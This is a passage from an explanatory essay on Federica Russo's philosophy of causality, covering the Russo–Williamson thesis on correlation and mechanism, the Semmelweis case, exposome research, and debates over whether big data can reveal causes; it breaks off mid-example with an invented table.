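# Federica Russo on causality, evidence and data-driven science

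## What it takes to establish a cause, according to Russo and Williamson

Federica Russo is a philosopher of science and technology at Utrecht University who works mainly on causality and evidence in medicine and the social sciences. Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. F. (Federica) Russo* page lists among her books a 2009 study of causal modelling and a 2014 survey of theories of causality, written with Phyllis Illari. She has also written with the epidemiologist Paolo Vineis on the exposome, which is all of a person's environmental exposures over a lifetime and the body's responses to them. Her best-known idea is a thesis she and the philosopher Jon Williamson put forward in 2007 about what evidence a scientist needs to say that A causes B. Other philosophers now call it the Russo–Williamson thesis.

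Predicting B from A takes much less than establishing that A causes B. *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences* (Shan and Williamson, 2021) uses the example of British bread prices and the sea level in Venice, which have risen together. Someone who knows the price of bread in a given year can make a fair guess at the sea level, but making bread cheaper would not lower it. In *Evidence and causality in the social and medical sciences*, a set of lecture slides from 2014, Russo used the case of smoking to argue that causes trigger actions and mere associations do not. That is a little too strong, since a worrying association can justify caution. Still, a causal claim, unlike a forecast, supports a judgement about what will happen if someone changes A.

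### The thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in the health sciences rest on evidence of both mechanisms and correlation. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restated the thesis more carefully. To establish that A causes B, one normally needs to establish that the two are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism explains instances of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

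A University of Kent page on the thesis spells out "appropriately correlated" as dependence given B's other known causes. With K standing for those other causes, the requirement is:

P(B | A, K) ≠ P(B | K)

In words, the probability of B given both A and K differs from the probability of B given K alone. Suppose that 10 in 100 smokers and 1 in 100 non-smokers develop lung cancer, and that smokers are more likely to carry a lighter. Across the whole population, people with lighters will then have more cancer. Among smokers, however, the rate will be 10 per cent with or without a lighter, so carrying a lighter fails the test. Williamson refers to potential confounders (variables correlated with both A and B) instead of known causes, and his wording is safer. Tar in the lungs is also a known cause of cancer, but it lies on the causal path from smoking to the disease, so holding it fixed could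 make a real dependence between smoking and cancer shrink or disappear.

In this literature, a mechanism may be a set of parts and activities organised to produce something, like the heart pumping blood, or a continuous process that carries a signal, like the current in a pacemaker's wire.

For Williamson, a causal claim is established when scientists may use it as evidence in further inquiries, which requires confidence that it is true and that later findings will not overturn it. Doctors can reasonably act on less. Precaution may justify a measure before anyone has shown that it works, if the measure costs little or delay is dangerous. The word "normally" allows for exceptions such as omissions. Failing to treat a patient can cause a blood clot, yet no mechanism runs from a treatment that never took place to the clot.

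A correlation between A and B is not enough to establish that A causes B, because many other things can produce it. B may cause A, or a third factor may cause both. The sample may be small, or the researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to correlate by chance. Two quantities may also rise over the same period for unrelated reasons, as the prevalence of coeliac disease and the spread of HIV did. For Russo and Williamson, the causal case differs from all of these because a mechanism leads from A to B.

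Two verdicts by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances and exposures cause cancer, show how evidence of a mechanism can change a causal judgment. In the first case, two large studies had found a correlation between mobile phone use and certain cancers, one of them at the highest levels of call time. The agency found the evidence of a mechanism weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and left the causal question open. In the second case, the agency at first had only limited evidence from human studies on aristolochic acid, a compound in some Chinese herbs, and drew no firm conclusion. Some years later the human evidence was still limited, but researchers had learned much more about how the compound acts in the body, and that was enough for the agency to call it a cause of cancer. Williamson cites both cases in support of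 the thesis, though the fact that a respected agency reasons this way doesn't quite prove that it should.

The thesis concerns how people establish causes, and someone who accepts it can hold almost any view of what a cause is. In 2007 Russo and Williamson used it to argue for an "epistemic" theory, on which causality is a matter of the beliefs a rational inquirer would form, but one can accept the thesis without accepting that theory.

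Russo and Williamson hold that establishing a cause takes evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, but the two kinds of evidence can come from the same study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random and compare the outcomes, which provides evidence of correlation. Because random assignment makes hidden confounding less likely, a clear difference between the groups is also some evidence that a mechanism lies behind it.

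### Childbed fever in Vienna

For childbed fever, an infection that killed many women soon after they gave birth, evidence of correlation came well before good evidence of a mechanism. In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics. Medical students and junior doctors trained in the first clinic, and midwives trained in the second. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, puts the average death rate from the fever at 10 per cent in the first clinic and little more than 3 per cent in the second.

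Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant physician in the first clinic in 1846, went through the rival explanations. To test overcrowding, for instance, he sorted 76 months of records by number of births and found that mortality did not rise with the number of births. In March 1847 a professor named Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the women who had died. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the dissecting room to the women they examined. In mid-May he introduced hand washing with a chlorine solution.

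Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the first clinic's figures from his publications:

| Period | Circumstances | Deaths / women admitted | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | No chlorine washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3 |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | Another assistant in charge, few autopsies | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9 |
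| April 1847 | Semmelweis back in post | 57 / 312 | 18.3 |
| May 1847 | Washing begins mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2 |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0 |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, each clinic lost 1.3 per cent of its patients. Deaths had also dropped in the winter of 1846–47, before anyone washed. Semmelweis answered this apparent difficulty by saying that his replacement, Breit, and Breit's students rarely took part in autopsies, and deaths did rise again when Semmelweis returned.

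The data had flaws. Healthier women managed to get into the second clinic, which had a better reputation, so comparing the two clinics exaggerates the effect of the doctors' hands. The first clinic had also sent dying women to other wards when the fever was at its worst. But Stang and colleagues calculated that the clinic would have had to transfer another 360 dying women in 1848 to hide a death rate like that of 1846. That is eight times the number of deaths it recorded in 1848, and they consider it unrealistic.

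The correlation was strong, but Semmelweis lacked a convincing mechanism. He could not say what the particles were or show how they got into the blood. Scholl points out that the clinical figures would have looked the same if traces of chlorinated lime on the doctors' hands had been curing the women. Semmelweis tried to establish a mechanism with nine experiments on rabbits. He put pus and similar fluids into the uterus, and the animals died with changes like those of childbed fever. The work was haphazard. As far as anyone knows, he ran no controls, and he used far more material than a hand could carry. One opponent, Friedrich Scanzoni, thought it trivial that such crude treatment would poison an animal. Another, Bernard Seyfert, doubted that healthy women had any path from the uterus to the bloodstream.

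Louis Pasteur did not culture the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from a patient's blood until some thirty years later. In the meantime, the first clinic kept up the washing half-heartedly after Semmelweis left, and its mortality reached 9.1 per cent in 1854, according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*.

The historical case fits the thesis fairly well. Even Joseph Skoda, who supported Semmelweis, thought that successful animal experiments would matter more than further statistics. However, Scholl faults Russo and Williamson for holding that only the germ theory of disease could have supplied the mechanism. He argues that, by the standards of 1850, a careful demonstration that cadaverous matter causes blood poisoning might have been enough. Nor does the thesis excuse the doctors who refused to wash their hands, since Williamson allows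 precautions before a cause is established when, as here, they are cheap and people are dying.

### Evidential Pluralism and Russo's idea of variation

The thesis has since grown into a broader position called Evidential Pluralism, which *Evidential monism, evidential pluralism, or evidential contextualism?* (Shan and Williamson 2022) divides into two norms. Object pluralism is the 2007 thesis that establishing a cause normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism. Under study pluralism, reviewers ought to assess association studies alongside mechanistic studies where both exist. An association study measures A and B together to see whether they are correlated. A mechanistic study looks for the links between them, such as an intermediate change in the body. Semmelweis's monthly tables are evidence of the first kind, association, while his rabbit experiments are mechanistic.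 The same study can be either type, depending on the question. A study linking a chemical to an early change in cells is an association study if the question is whether the chemical causes that change, and a mechanistic study if the question is whether it causes the cancer that may follow.

Study pluralism conflicts with evidence-based medicine as it is usually practised. Practitioners rank studies by design, with randomised trials near the top, and the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine put "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest level of its 2011 ranking. Williamson thinks that ranking studies this way has led to deaths. In the early 1980s doctors had a machine that oxygenated blood outside the body for newborns with failing lungs. They understood well how it worked, and observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20 to about 80 per cent. Researchers still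 ran at least six randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. In Williamson's view, the earlier evidence had arguably already established that the machine improved survival.

Russo co-wrote some of the work that applied the thesis to medical practice, including a 2018 handbook on evaluating evidence of mechanisms. Williamson and his other collaborators were chiefly responsible for extending it to social science and for the two named norms. In the 2014 slides, Russo compares combining the two kinds of evidence to reinforced concrete, in which two materials make up for each other's weaknesses. Evidence of mechanisms helps to deal with confounding, and when several mechanisms have opposing effects, evidence of correlation helps to show which effect is stronger.

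She had reached a similar view of social science before the joint paper. De Vreese's 2006 collection *Pluralism in the Philosophy of Causation* contains an article in which Russo takes issue with a tradition that goes back to David Hume. Humeans hold that people arrive at causes by noticing regularities, one kind of event always following another. Russo argues that social scientists look for variation. Take the simple equation

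Y = bX + e

where X might be years of schooling, Y income, and e everything the model leaves out. The coefficient b gives the change in Y that goes with a change of one unit in X. What researchers test is whether the one shifts with the other, and by how much. Variation comes first, in her view, because regularity and stability are always the regularity or stability *of* some variation.

But she did not think variation was enough. The coefficient also has to be stable across settings, and researchers have to rule out confounders. They use background knowledge to choose the variables and form the causal hypothesis, which they state beforehand and then test. Russo contrasted this procedure with computer algorithms meant to infer causal structure from the data themselves. Since correlations can be spurious, she wrote, "we also have to exhibit a plausible mechanism". This is close to the joint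 thesis of the following year, though "plausible" is a weaker requirement than "established". She developed the account in her 2009 book, subtitled *Measuring Variations*. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch later borrowed the idea of variation for a more optimistic view of what can be learned from data.

### Causes without known mechanisms

Medicine has rightly accepted many causes before anyone knew how they worked. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses this point against the thesis, citing aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. He argues that comparative studies were enough in these cases. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Alex Broadbent describes a "black box" stance among epidemiologists, which holds that they can and should infer causes without first discovering the mechanisms. He calls the discovery of mechanisms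 "a good goal, but a lousy method".

Williamson replies that the thesis requires knowing that a mechanism exists, not knowing its details. Comparative studies can sometimes establish this by elimination. If enough independent, high-quality studies agree and find a large effect, researchers can rule out confounding, chance, unrelated trends and the other non-causal explanations, and nothing else they know counts against a mechanism, then some mechanism must be at work, even if nobody can describe it. With aspirin, people could establish that *something* in the body linked the tablet to the relief.

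A tongue-in-cheek paper that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001 shows why the last of those conditions matters. It reported a randomised trial in which someone prayed, in 2000, for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The patients who were prayed for had shorter stays. It is hard to say what is wrong with the trial from its design alone. Yet almost nobody would accept the result, because a mechanism that runs backwards in time conflicts with accepted science.

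The reply saves the thesis from Howick's examples, but it also makes the second requirement easier to meet in some cases. If good statistics can establish that a mechanism exists, then in favourable cases the requirement calls for no new research, only a check for evidence against the mechanism. Semmelweis's figures come close to being such a case, so Vienna illustrates the thesis less clearly than it first appears to. Williamson answers that the conditions are very rarely met in practice and that he found hardly any examples in IARC's evaluations. Donald Gillies, another philosopher of medicine, prefers to weaken the thesis, requiring only an established correlation and a plausible mechanism. He thinks that researchers had established by 1976 that smoking causes lung cancer, when the mechanism was plausible but unconfirmed. The choice between the two versions depends on how one interprets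 cases like smoking, on which historians and philosophers disagree.

### Bias and motivated reasoning

Some critics accept that mechanisms matter but worry about reviewers counting them as evidence, because it is easy to invent a persuasive story about how a treatment works. Miriam Solomon observes that such stories give an illusion of completeness, since there may always be other, hidden mechanisms. Doctors once had mechanistic reasons for bloodletting and for putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration gave the drug aducanumab accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence, and the drug failed. Howick adds that drug companies would welcome looser standards. Andreoletti and Teira argue that a rule such as "approve after two positive trials" is harder to game than a standard that requires judgement, and Evidential Pluralism requires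 several judgements.

Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) answer these charges in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* Williamson is one of the four authors, but Russo is not. They argue that mechanistic studies don't share a single design, so it is a mistake to rank them all below trials. A mechanistic study can be a randomised trial, an animal experiment, a simulation or a set of interviews, and reviewers can check each for the faults typical of its design. Where no checklist exists, as for some computer simulations, reviewers can write one. Requiring them to examine all the relevant studies also leaves less room for cherry-picking, and studies with different weaknesses can compensate for one another. They add that mechanistic research often has less industry funding than clinical trials do.

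The medical failures are weaker evidence against the thesis than they seem. In most of them, people treated a mechanism as a substitute for a correlation that nobody had established, which the thesis rules out as firmly as the reverse. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. Jones and colleagues point out that their standard is higher than the orthodox one, because it requires confidence that further research will not overturn the verdict. They rely on procedure to protect against reviewers with a stake in the outcome, and their model is IARC, with its open calls for evidence, divided working groups and strict rules on conflicts of interest. Those safeguards may well work, but they come from IARC's rules rather than from Evidential Pluralism, so a panel could accept both of Evidential Pluralism's norms without adopting any of the safeguards.

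## Russo's case that large data sets do not replace mechanisms

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in "The End of Theory" that scientists with enough data could do without models and hypotheses, because algorithms would find the patterns. Vineis (2025), in *Causality and exposome*, quotes the article's central line, "Correlation is enough." If Anderson was right, the Russo–Williamson thesis describes how science worked when data were scarce, and scientists no longer need to look for mechanisms.

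In a radio interview with WNYC Studios soon afterwards, Anderson took back the word "obsolete", which his headline had applied to the scientific method, and called data-led research an extra tool, like the microscope. He gave the example of Google, which ranks web pages by the links between them without knowing why people made the links. He also cited the biologist Craig Venter, who sequences the DNA in samples of sea water and can detect an unknown species without knowing what it looks like or how it lives.

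Neither example involves a causal claim, so Russo could accept both. Their disagreement starts with Anderson's further suggestion that such methods may allow people "to act in the absence of knowledge". A forecast is enough for some actions, such as stocking umbrellas before a wet week, but not for changing an outcome, as the example of bread prices and the sea level in Venice showed.

### Big data in the social sciences

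Russo co-authored two papers on big data in the social sciences. In *D’abord les données, ensuite la méthode?*, Plantin and Russo (2016) ask whether the search for correlations without theory is bringing back determinism, roughly the idea that fixed laws determine what happens in society as they do the path of a planet. They point out that social scientists have long worked with large amounts of data, such as survey questionnaires. As the data grew, researchers gradually gave up the determinism they had inherited from the natural sciences and developed their own methods based on statistical modelling. Plantin and Russo therefore don't take the excitement about the size of data sets as a sign that determinism is returning. They see a mismatch between massive, heterogeneous data and the methods and infrastructures social scientists have for handling them.

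This history counts against Anderson's forecast but cannot refute it. He expected more data to make models unnecessary, whereas earlier growth in data led social scientists to rely on models more. He could reply that petabytes of data differ in kind from survey data. The argument also supports the 2007 thesis only indirectly, since a statistical model can describe how variables move together without including any mechanism.

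Russo and two demographers are more explicit about mechanisms in *Big Data, Demography, and Causality* (Wunsch, Gourbin and Russo, 2024). They reviewed 63 population journals from 2015 to 2022 to see how far researchers use big data to study the main demographic phenomena. They found that demographers still prefer numerical sources and use digital media data or images less.

Wunsch and colleagues grant that big data can improve explanations in demography, because the data sets contain so many observations and variables. The gain is greatest when researchers can link data about the same individual. For instance, a researcher can do little to explain why some occupations have higher mortality than others with only a register of deaths, but much more if each person's entry can be linked to their census and hospital records. Even so, they hold that causal knowledge requires someone to "propose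 and test a suitable mechanism" that explains why variation in one variable produces variation in another.

That wording combines Russo's earlier idea of variation with the thesis she shares with Williamson. It also calls for a mechanism that has passed a test, which is better supported than the plausible mechanism of her 2006 article but may fall short of the established one of the joint thesis. The journal review doesn't help to decide between these standards, because it is evidence only of which data demographers use. The case for requiring a mechanism rests on the general point that correlations have many non-causal explanations.

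Virginia Ghiara, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Kent with support from Williamson and Russo, develops that point in *Inferring causation from big data in the social sciences* (2019). She argues that data-driven methods of finding causes can suffer from bias however sophisticated they are, and that researchers should follow the Russo–Williamson thesis to overcome this. One of her examples is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female ones. Within most departments, however, the gap shrank or reversed, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation in a whole population vanishes or reverses within its parts. Data on more applicants would not have resolved it. To know which figures to trust, one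 has to know how admissions worked, specifically that the departments made the decisions.

Ghiara also examines migration from Mexico to the United States, where people who know migrants are more likely to migrate. Earlier migrants may help their friends with the journey, or their example may create an expectation that young people will go. They may also build shared resources that make the trip cheaper for everyone. Each of these mechanisms would produce much the same correlation. Ghiara therefore argues for combining statistical data with interviews and ethnographic work, which can reveal why people left.

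Russo argues that large data sets can, in some circumstances, provide evidence of the entities and activities that make up a mechanism, and that researchers can use them to trace a process as it unfolds. If she is right, Anderson was wrong to let scientists stop at correlations, because the same data could also have helped them find mechanisms. Her example is biomedical research on biomarkers, which are measurable biological traces of an exposure, an early change in the body or a disease.

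### From an exposure to a disease

Russo's main biomedical case is research on the exposome. It resembles the kind of science Anderson had in mind, because researchers gather huge numbers of measurements and look for associations without a strong theory of what causes the disease. One such project, EXPOsOMICS, ran from 2012 to 2017 with 8.7 million euros from the European Commission and Vineis as principal investigator. Canali (2016), in *Big Data, epistemology and causality*, studied how its researchers worked and found that the associations were only a starting point.

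The researchers first estimate people's exposures using cohort studies, which follow thousands of participants for years and collect questionnaires, interviews and physical samples. To estimate exposure to air pollution, for example, they enter each participant's postcode into a statistical model along with data on local traffic, population density and industry.

They then look for traces of these exposures inside the body. "Omics" technologies measure whole classes of molecules in a sample, such as its proteins or the small molecules involved in metabolism. Toxic substances from polluted air soon disappear from the blood, but some bind to albumin, a blood protein, where researchers can detect them for longer. Researchers typically analyse one molecular feature at a time. They might estimate how birth weight changes with the level of a molecule, after allowing for the mother's weight and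 education.

With thousands of variables, such a search finds too many correlations. Suppose people with high blood glucose have colon cancer more often. Glucose might contribute to the cancer, the cancer might raise glucose, or something else might cause both. Canali points out that glucose could be a useful predictor in all three cases, but that a policy to reduce it in people's diets could prevent cancer only in the first. EXPOsOMICS was supposed to inform policy, so its researchers had to find out which case was true.

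For this they used a method they call "meet in the middle". In a 2011 study of breast and colon cancer, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues listed molecular markers associated with the disease and markers associated with exposures, then looked for markers on both lists. Such a marker may be an *intermediate* biomarker, a trace of something that happens between the exposure and the disease. They discarded candidates using statistics and evidence about disease mechanisms from earlier experiments and a database of human metabolism. According to Canali, the probable link they found involved dietary fibre.

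Finally, researchers have to fit the marker into a known disease process, since a marker can appear on both lists and still be a side effect. Vineis, Illari and Russo (2017), in *Causality in cancer research*, illustrate this with red meat. Population studies had consistently found more colon cancer among people who eat it, and the discovery that carcinogenic nitroso-compounds form in their intestines confirmed that the meat was a cause. Biologists also know of several ways a substance can promote cancer. Some exposures cause mutations, while others, such as chronic inflammation, help mutated cells multiply. In sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia, a mould toxin called aflatoxin B1 causes mutations and inflammation from hepatitis B helps the mutated cells multiply, and together they raise the risk of liver cancer. A researcher who knows this can see why a marker of inflammation might matter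 even if inflammation causes no mutations.

Vineis and colleagues argue that precise measurement does not replace this last step. Measuring a pollutant in the air and a molecular change in the blood puts both on a chemical scale, which is an advance on asking people where they live. But a correlation between the two is still an association, only at a finer level. Health authorities also cannot do much with the molecular marker itself. They can act on polluted air or poor working conditions, so they need to know that those are the causes.

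Canali takes the project to refute the claim that big data make causal knowledge redundant, because its researchers used existing causal knowledge to choose variables and clean the data, and were trying to produce new causal knowledge. It does refute the claim for research with aims like these. But a clinic that only wanted to pick out patients for screening could use glucose as a predictor without answering the causal question.

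### Putting the whole exposome into one model

Some exposome researchers skip most of these steps. In his 2025 commentary, Vineis complains that researchers now commonly put every measurable part of the exposome into a single machine learning model, with too little thought about how the variables may cause one another. Russo commented on a draft, but the complaint is Vineis's. It builds on a paper by Ponzano and colleagues, from whom he adapts an example.

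Researchers studying the causes of cardiovascular disease have data on hundreds of possible risk factors. Their model ranks obesity as the best predictor, followed by eating ultra-processed food and socio-economic status. This ranking doesn't show that obesity is the main cause or that diet matters less, because ultra-processed food may cause the disease partly by making people obese. Socio-economic status is even harder to place in the causal order, because it influences both what people eat and whether they become obese. So a factor near the bottom of the ranking might be the best one to change.

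The ranking may be a good ranking of predictors, but people can misread it as a list of causes in order of importance, and nothing in it shows that this is a mistake. The danger is similar to that of holding tar fixed when estimating the effect of smoking. To avoid it, Vineis wants researchers to propose a biological model of how diet and obesity affect the heart, and to state their assumptions about the other variables, for instance by drawing a graph with arrows from causes to effects. His remedy is broader than the Russo–Williamson thesis because he also recommends the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose graphs let researchers reason about interventions once they have assumed a causal structure. The graph doesn't have to describe how each cause produces its effect, although Vineis thinks that researchers need biology to draw it correctly in this example.

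### Mechanisms as channels for information

Socio-economic status is a difficult case for anyone who wants a mechanism behind every cause. Philosophers have usually explained how causes produce their effects in terms suited to physics or cell biology, and it is not obvious how to explain in those terms how a low income could produce a tumour. Illari and Russo argue in *Information channels and biomarkers of disease* (2016) that the traditional accounts make poor sense of the causal links in biomarker research, and that an account based on information does better. Illari had already defended such an account on her own.

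They start from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that a causal process can carry a mark. If someone dents a moving car, the dent travels with it. The car's shadow cannot carry a mark, so the shadow's movement is not a causal process. Later versions of the theory required a causal process to transmit a physical quantity such as energy or momentum. That works for colliding billiard balls but is of little help with poverty. Describing organised parts and activities can explain how smoking changes the chemical tags on a gene, but Vineis and colleagues think it does less to explain the continuous process from the first cigarette to the disease.

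Illari and Russo keep Salmon's idea of a mark but drop the restriction to physics. Researchers in this field already describe biomarkers as signals. On the informational account, a mechanism is a channel along which information passes, and researchers use biomarkers to detect that information along the way. Cancer researchers mostly observe people instead of experimenting on them, so they mostly cannot introduce marks themselves and look for marks that exposures have already left. They use their knowledge of biochemistry to decide where to look.

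The account can cover very different causes because it doesn't require the same thing to pass all the way from cause to effect. A chemical can bind to a receptor in a cell. Losing a job can change how a person sleeps and eats, and those changes can affect hormones and inflammation. Vineis observes that both kinds of case involve a stressor and something that receives it.

In *Reconstructing the mixed mechanisms of health*, Ghiara and Russo (2019) propose "sociomarkers", which would trace the social steps towards a disease as biomarkers trace the biological ones. Epidemiologists normally measure social position by education, occupation and income. In a summary of the paper, Russo treats these as proxies and asks for markers of the social causes at work, which researchers could find by making better use of the large data sets they already have. Ghiara suggests adverse childhood experiences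 as a sociomarker. She acknowledges the possible objection that such experiences may cause later illness in their own right instead of being signs of a process that began with the family's circumstances.

A weakness of the informational account is its breadth. Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, and the yellowing carries information about their risk of lung cancer, in the ordinary sense that seeing it helps someone guess the risk, but it plays no part in causing the cancer. To distinguish the yellowing from the changes in the lung, researchers need biological knowledge that the concept of information doesn't supply. Vineis, Illari and Russo admit that "information" is still poorly defined in exposome research, and explain that they use "information transmission" to mean how scientists *reconstruct* the link from different pieces of evidence. Understood that way, the account helpfully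 describes what researchers are looking for, but doesn't give them a way to test whether they have found it.

### Does exposome research fit the thesis?

Canali used the EXPOsOMICS project in 2016 to defend causal knowledge against Anderson's view. In *Evaluating evidential pluralism in epidemiology* (2019), he used it to criticise the Russo–Williamson thesis. Russo and Vineis had claimed in 2016 that molecular epidemiology "goes beyond associations" and can in principle shed light on mechanisms. Canali doubted this after reading the project's publications and interviewing its researchers.

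Canali found that the researchers used their molecular data mostly to find more associations. A molecular profile of a blood sample is a static list of what is in it. It may include some parts of a mechanism, but it doesn't show what they do or how they are organised. The profiles are also open to confounding, which evidence of mechanisms is supposed to help with. Canali quotes an earlier paper in which Vineis himself said that a main challenge was to find out whether an intermediate biomarker lies on the causal path at all. Canali also criticises the thesis more generally for sorting evidence into two fixed kinds, when in practice what a data set is evidence *for* depends on how researchers use it.

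The general criticism is easier to answer because Shan and Williamson already classify studies by the question at hand. A correlation between a pollutant and a change in a protein can therefore count as evidence of a mechanism for cancer if other research connects the protein to the disease.

Russo can concede much of the specific criticism, and in 2017 she and her co-authors more or less did so when they wrote that molecular measurements on their own yield only finer associations. Canali also suggests a way to defend the thesis, which is that it could require researchers to *use* evidence of a mechanism without requiring every project to *produce* it. Epidemiologists would then supply the correlations, and laboratory scientists much of the evidence about mechanisms. This is the best reply available, and it agrees with what the researchers told him. One of them described laboratory work on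 mechanisms as the ultimate way to validate a result, but added that "we're not at this stage".

The reply weakens the claim that exposome research itself goes beyond associations to a hope about what it may contribute to. Canali has a further concern, because epidemiologists help to set air quality standards, and made the case against smoking, often without direct evidence of a mechanism. Williamson's distinction between knowing that a mechanism exists and knowing its details resolves some of these cases, and in others governments may reasonably act before anyone has established a cause.

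None of this supports Anderson, because if large molecular data sets mostly yield associations, there is reason to expect that collecting more of them will not be enough. One of the researchers Canali interviewed cited a 2011 study by Wang and colleagues as an example of what else is needed. They first searched broadly and found molecules correlated with cardiovascular disease. Then, in a long series of further experiments, some of them on animals, they traced the molecules back to a fat found in meat and eggs and forward to damage in the blood vessels. They treated the molecular data as evidence of a mechanism only after those experiments.

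## The opposing view that variation in data can reveal causes

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch thinks that scientists with enough data can find causes, and that the best machine learning programs already do. Anderson, by contrast, thought that scientists with enough data could stop looking for causes. Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, call Pietsch's work the most systematic and rigorous argument for the view that more data is generally better. Their chapter appears in a handbook that Russo edited with Illari, but the opinions in it are their own.

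Pietsch agrees that counting is a poor way to find causes. In enumerative induction, someone sees A and B together many times, never sees one without the other, and concludes that they always go together. It is hard to say how many cases are enough, or which of the countless things that occur together matter. In variational induction, one compares cases whose circumstances differ. The main technique is the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous in the nineteenth century. It uses two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except one circumstance. That circumstance is causally relevant if the phenomenon occurs only in the case that has it, and irrelevant if the phenomenon occurs in both.

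Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the example of a room with several light switches and several ceiling lights. Someone who flips one switch at a time, and leaves the others alone, soon learns which switch controls which light, even if she knows nothing about the wiring. She learns more from one flip than from a hundred evenings on which the switch was up and the light was on. Pietsch regards randomised trials as a statistical version of the same comparison.

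Pietsch argues that the most successful algorithms work in roughly this way. A decision tree sorts patients by whichever circumstance best separates those who fell ill from those who didn't, then repeats the step within each group. From the second step on, it compares patients who are already alike in some respects. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and training tends to strengthen the influence of inputs that make a difference to the outcome. Suppose a program has to predict whether a street is wet from data on rain and on whether people are wearing raincoats. Raincoats go with wet streets 95 per cent of the time. A program that relied on raincoats would make mistakes it could avoid by relying on rain, so training should remove their influence. Pietsch takes the success of such programs in predicting reliably and helping people intervene as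 evidence that they at least sometimes identify causes.

Pietsch grants that the argument depends on several assumptions. The cases must be homogeneous, meaning that nothing else that could affect the outcome differs between them. Galli (2023) explains in *Causal Inference from Big Data?* that researchers must also know all the potentially relevant variables, and that the data must cover all the relevant combinations of their values. Pietsch calls these assumptions "external", and claims to avoid "internal" ones about which variables cause which. The external assumptions are still demanding, since the program in the example learns to ignore raincoats only because someone thought to record the rain.

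According to Canali and Ratti, Pietsch borrowed the word "variational" from Russo. Pietsch himself credits the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen with the term "variational induction", and Russo with the emphasis on variation over regularity. But Russo also wants a hypothesis stated beforehand and a mechanism, whereas Pietsch thinks variation can be enough to reveal causes under the right conditions.

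### More data and biased data

Pietsch holds that a conclusion gains support from varied evidence, so a million more records of the same kind may add little. If two light switches are always flipped together, watching them can't reveal which one controls the light. Finding out requires cases in which the switches move separately, and a larger data set is more likely to contain some. Canali and Ratti find the same reasoning in cancer genetics. In a 2013 review, Vogelstein and colleagues noted that drug developers had neglected mutations in the genes that normally suppress tumours, because too little was known about the biological pathways involved. They proposed addressing this with more data of more types.

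More data does not help with bias, however. Suppose that half the people in a country have had a certain infection, but that those who have had it are slightly keener to answer a survey about it, so that they make up 52 per cent of the respondents. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is a range that would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 unbiased surveys. For n respondents it is approximately:

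0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / n)

| Respondents | Interval | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.9% to 55.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 51.0% to 53.0% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 51.9% to 52.1% | No |

The survey is wrong by two percentage points at every sample size. With 1,000 respondents, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true value, but from about 2,400 onwards it is too narrow. The largest survey would therefore give readers the most reason to feel sure of a wrong answer.

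In India in 2021, the larger of two surveys was also less accurate in estimating how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares both surveys with figures from a national vaccination portal. The larger survey, which did not use a random sample, had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37 per cent. The smaller one had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14 per cent.

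Some statisticians call this the "Big Data paradox". Canali and Ratti dislike the name because the result surprises only people who assumed that more data is always better. They also object to the researcher Pavlos Msaouel's statement that the intervals of larger studies are less likely to contain the truth, which they think is misleading. They are right about unbiased studies, whose intervals should contain the truth equally often at any size. But Msaouel's statement is correct when there is a fixed bias, as the invented survey shows. Canali and Ratti prefer the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's definition, in which random error shrinks as a study grows and systematic error does not.

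Pietsch could fairly reply that a skewed sample breaks his conditions, and that he never claimed size would make up for that. But researchers must still find out whether the conditions hold, and having more data can make that harder. Canali and Ratti point out that the more data researchers have, the less time and money they can spend checking each part of it. They add that data from digital devices often over-represent some social groups. Correcting the invented survey would require knowing why people chose to answer it. This is knowledge of how the data came about rather than of how a cause produces its effect, so the example supports Russo's caution about big data more directly than it supports her thesis about mechanisms.

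### Which variable is the cause?

Even a large and unbiased data set can leave it open which of two things causes the other. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 people for inflammation of the gut (X) and for a certain bacterium (Y). Half of them have inflammation, so P(X=1) = 0.5. The bacterium is present in 80 per cent of the people with inflammation and 20 per cent of the others, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. These invented figures give the following table:

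| | Bacterium (Y=1) | No bacterium (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation (X=1) | 400 | 100 |
| No inflammation (X=0) | 100 | 400 |

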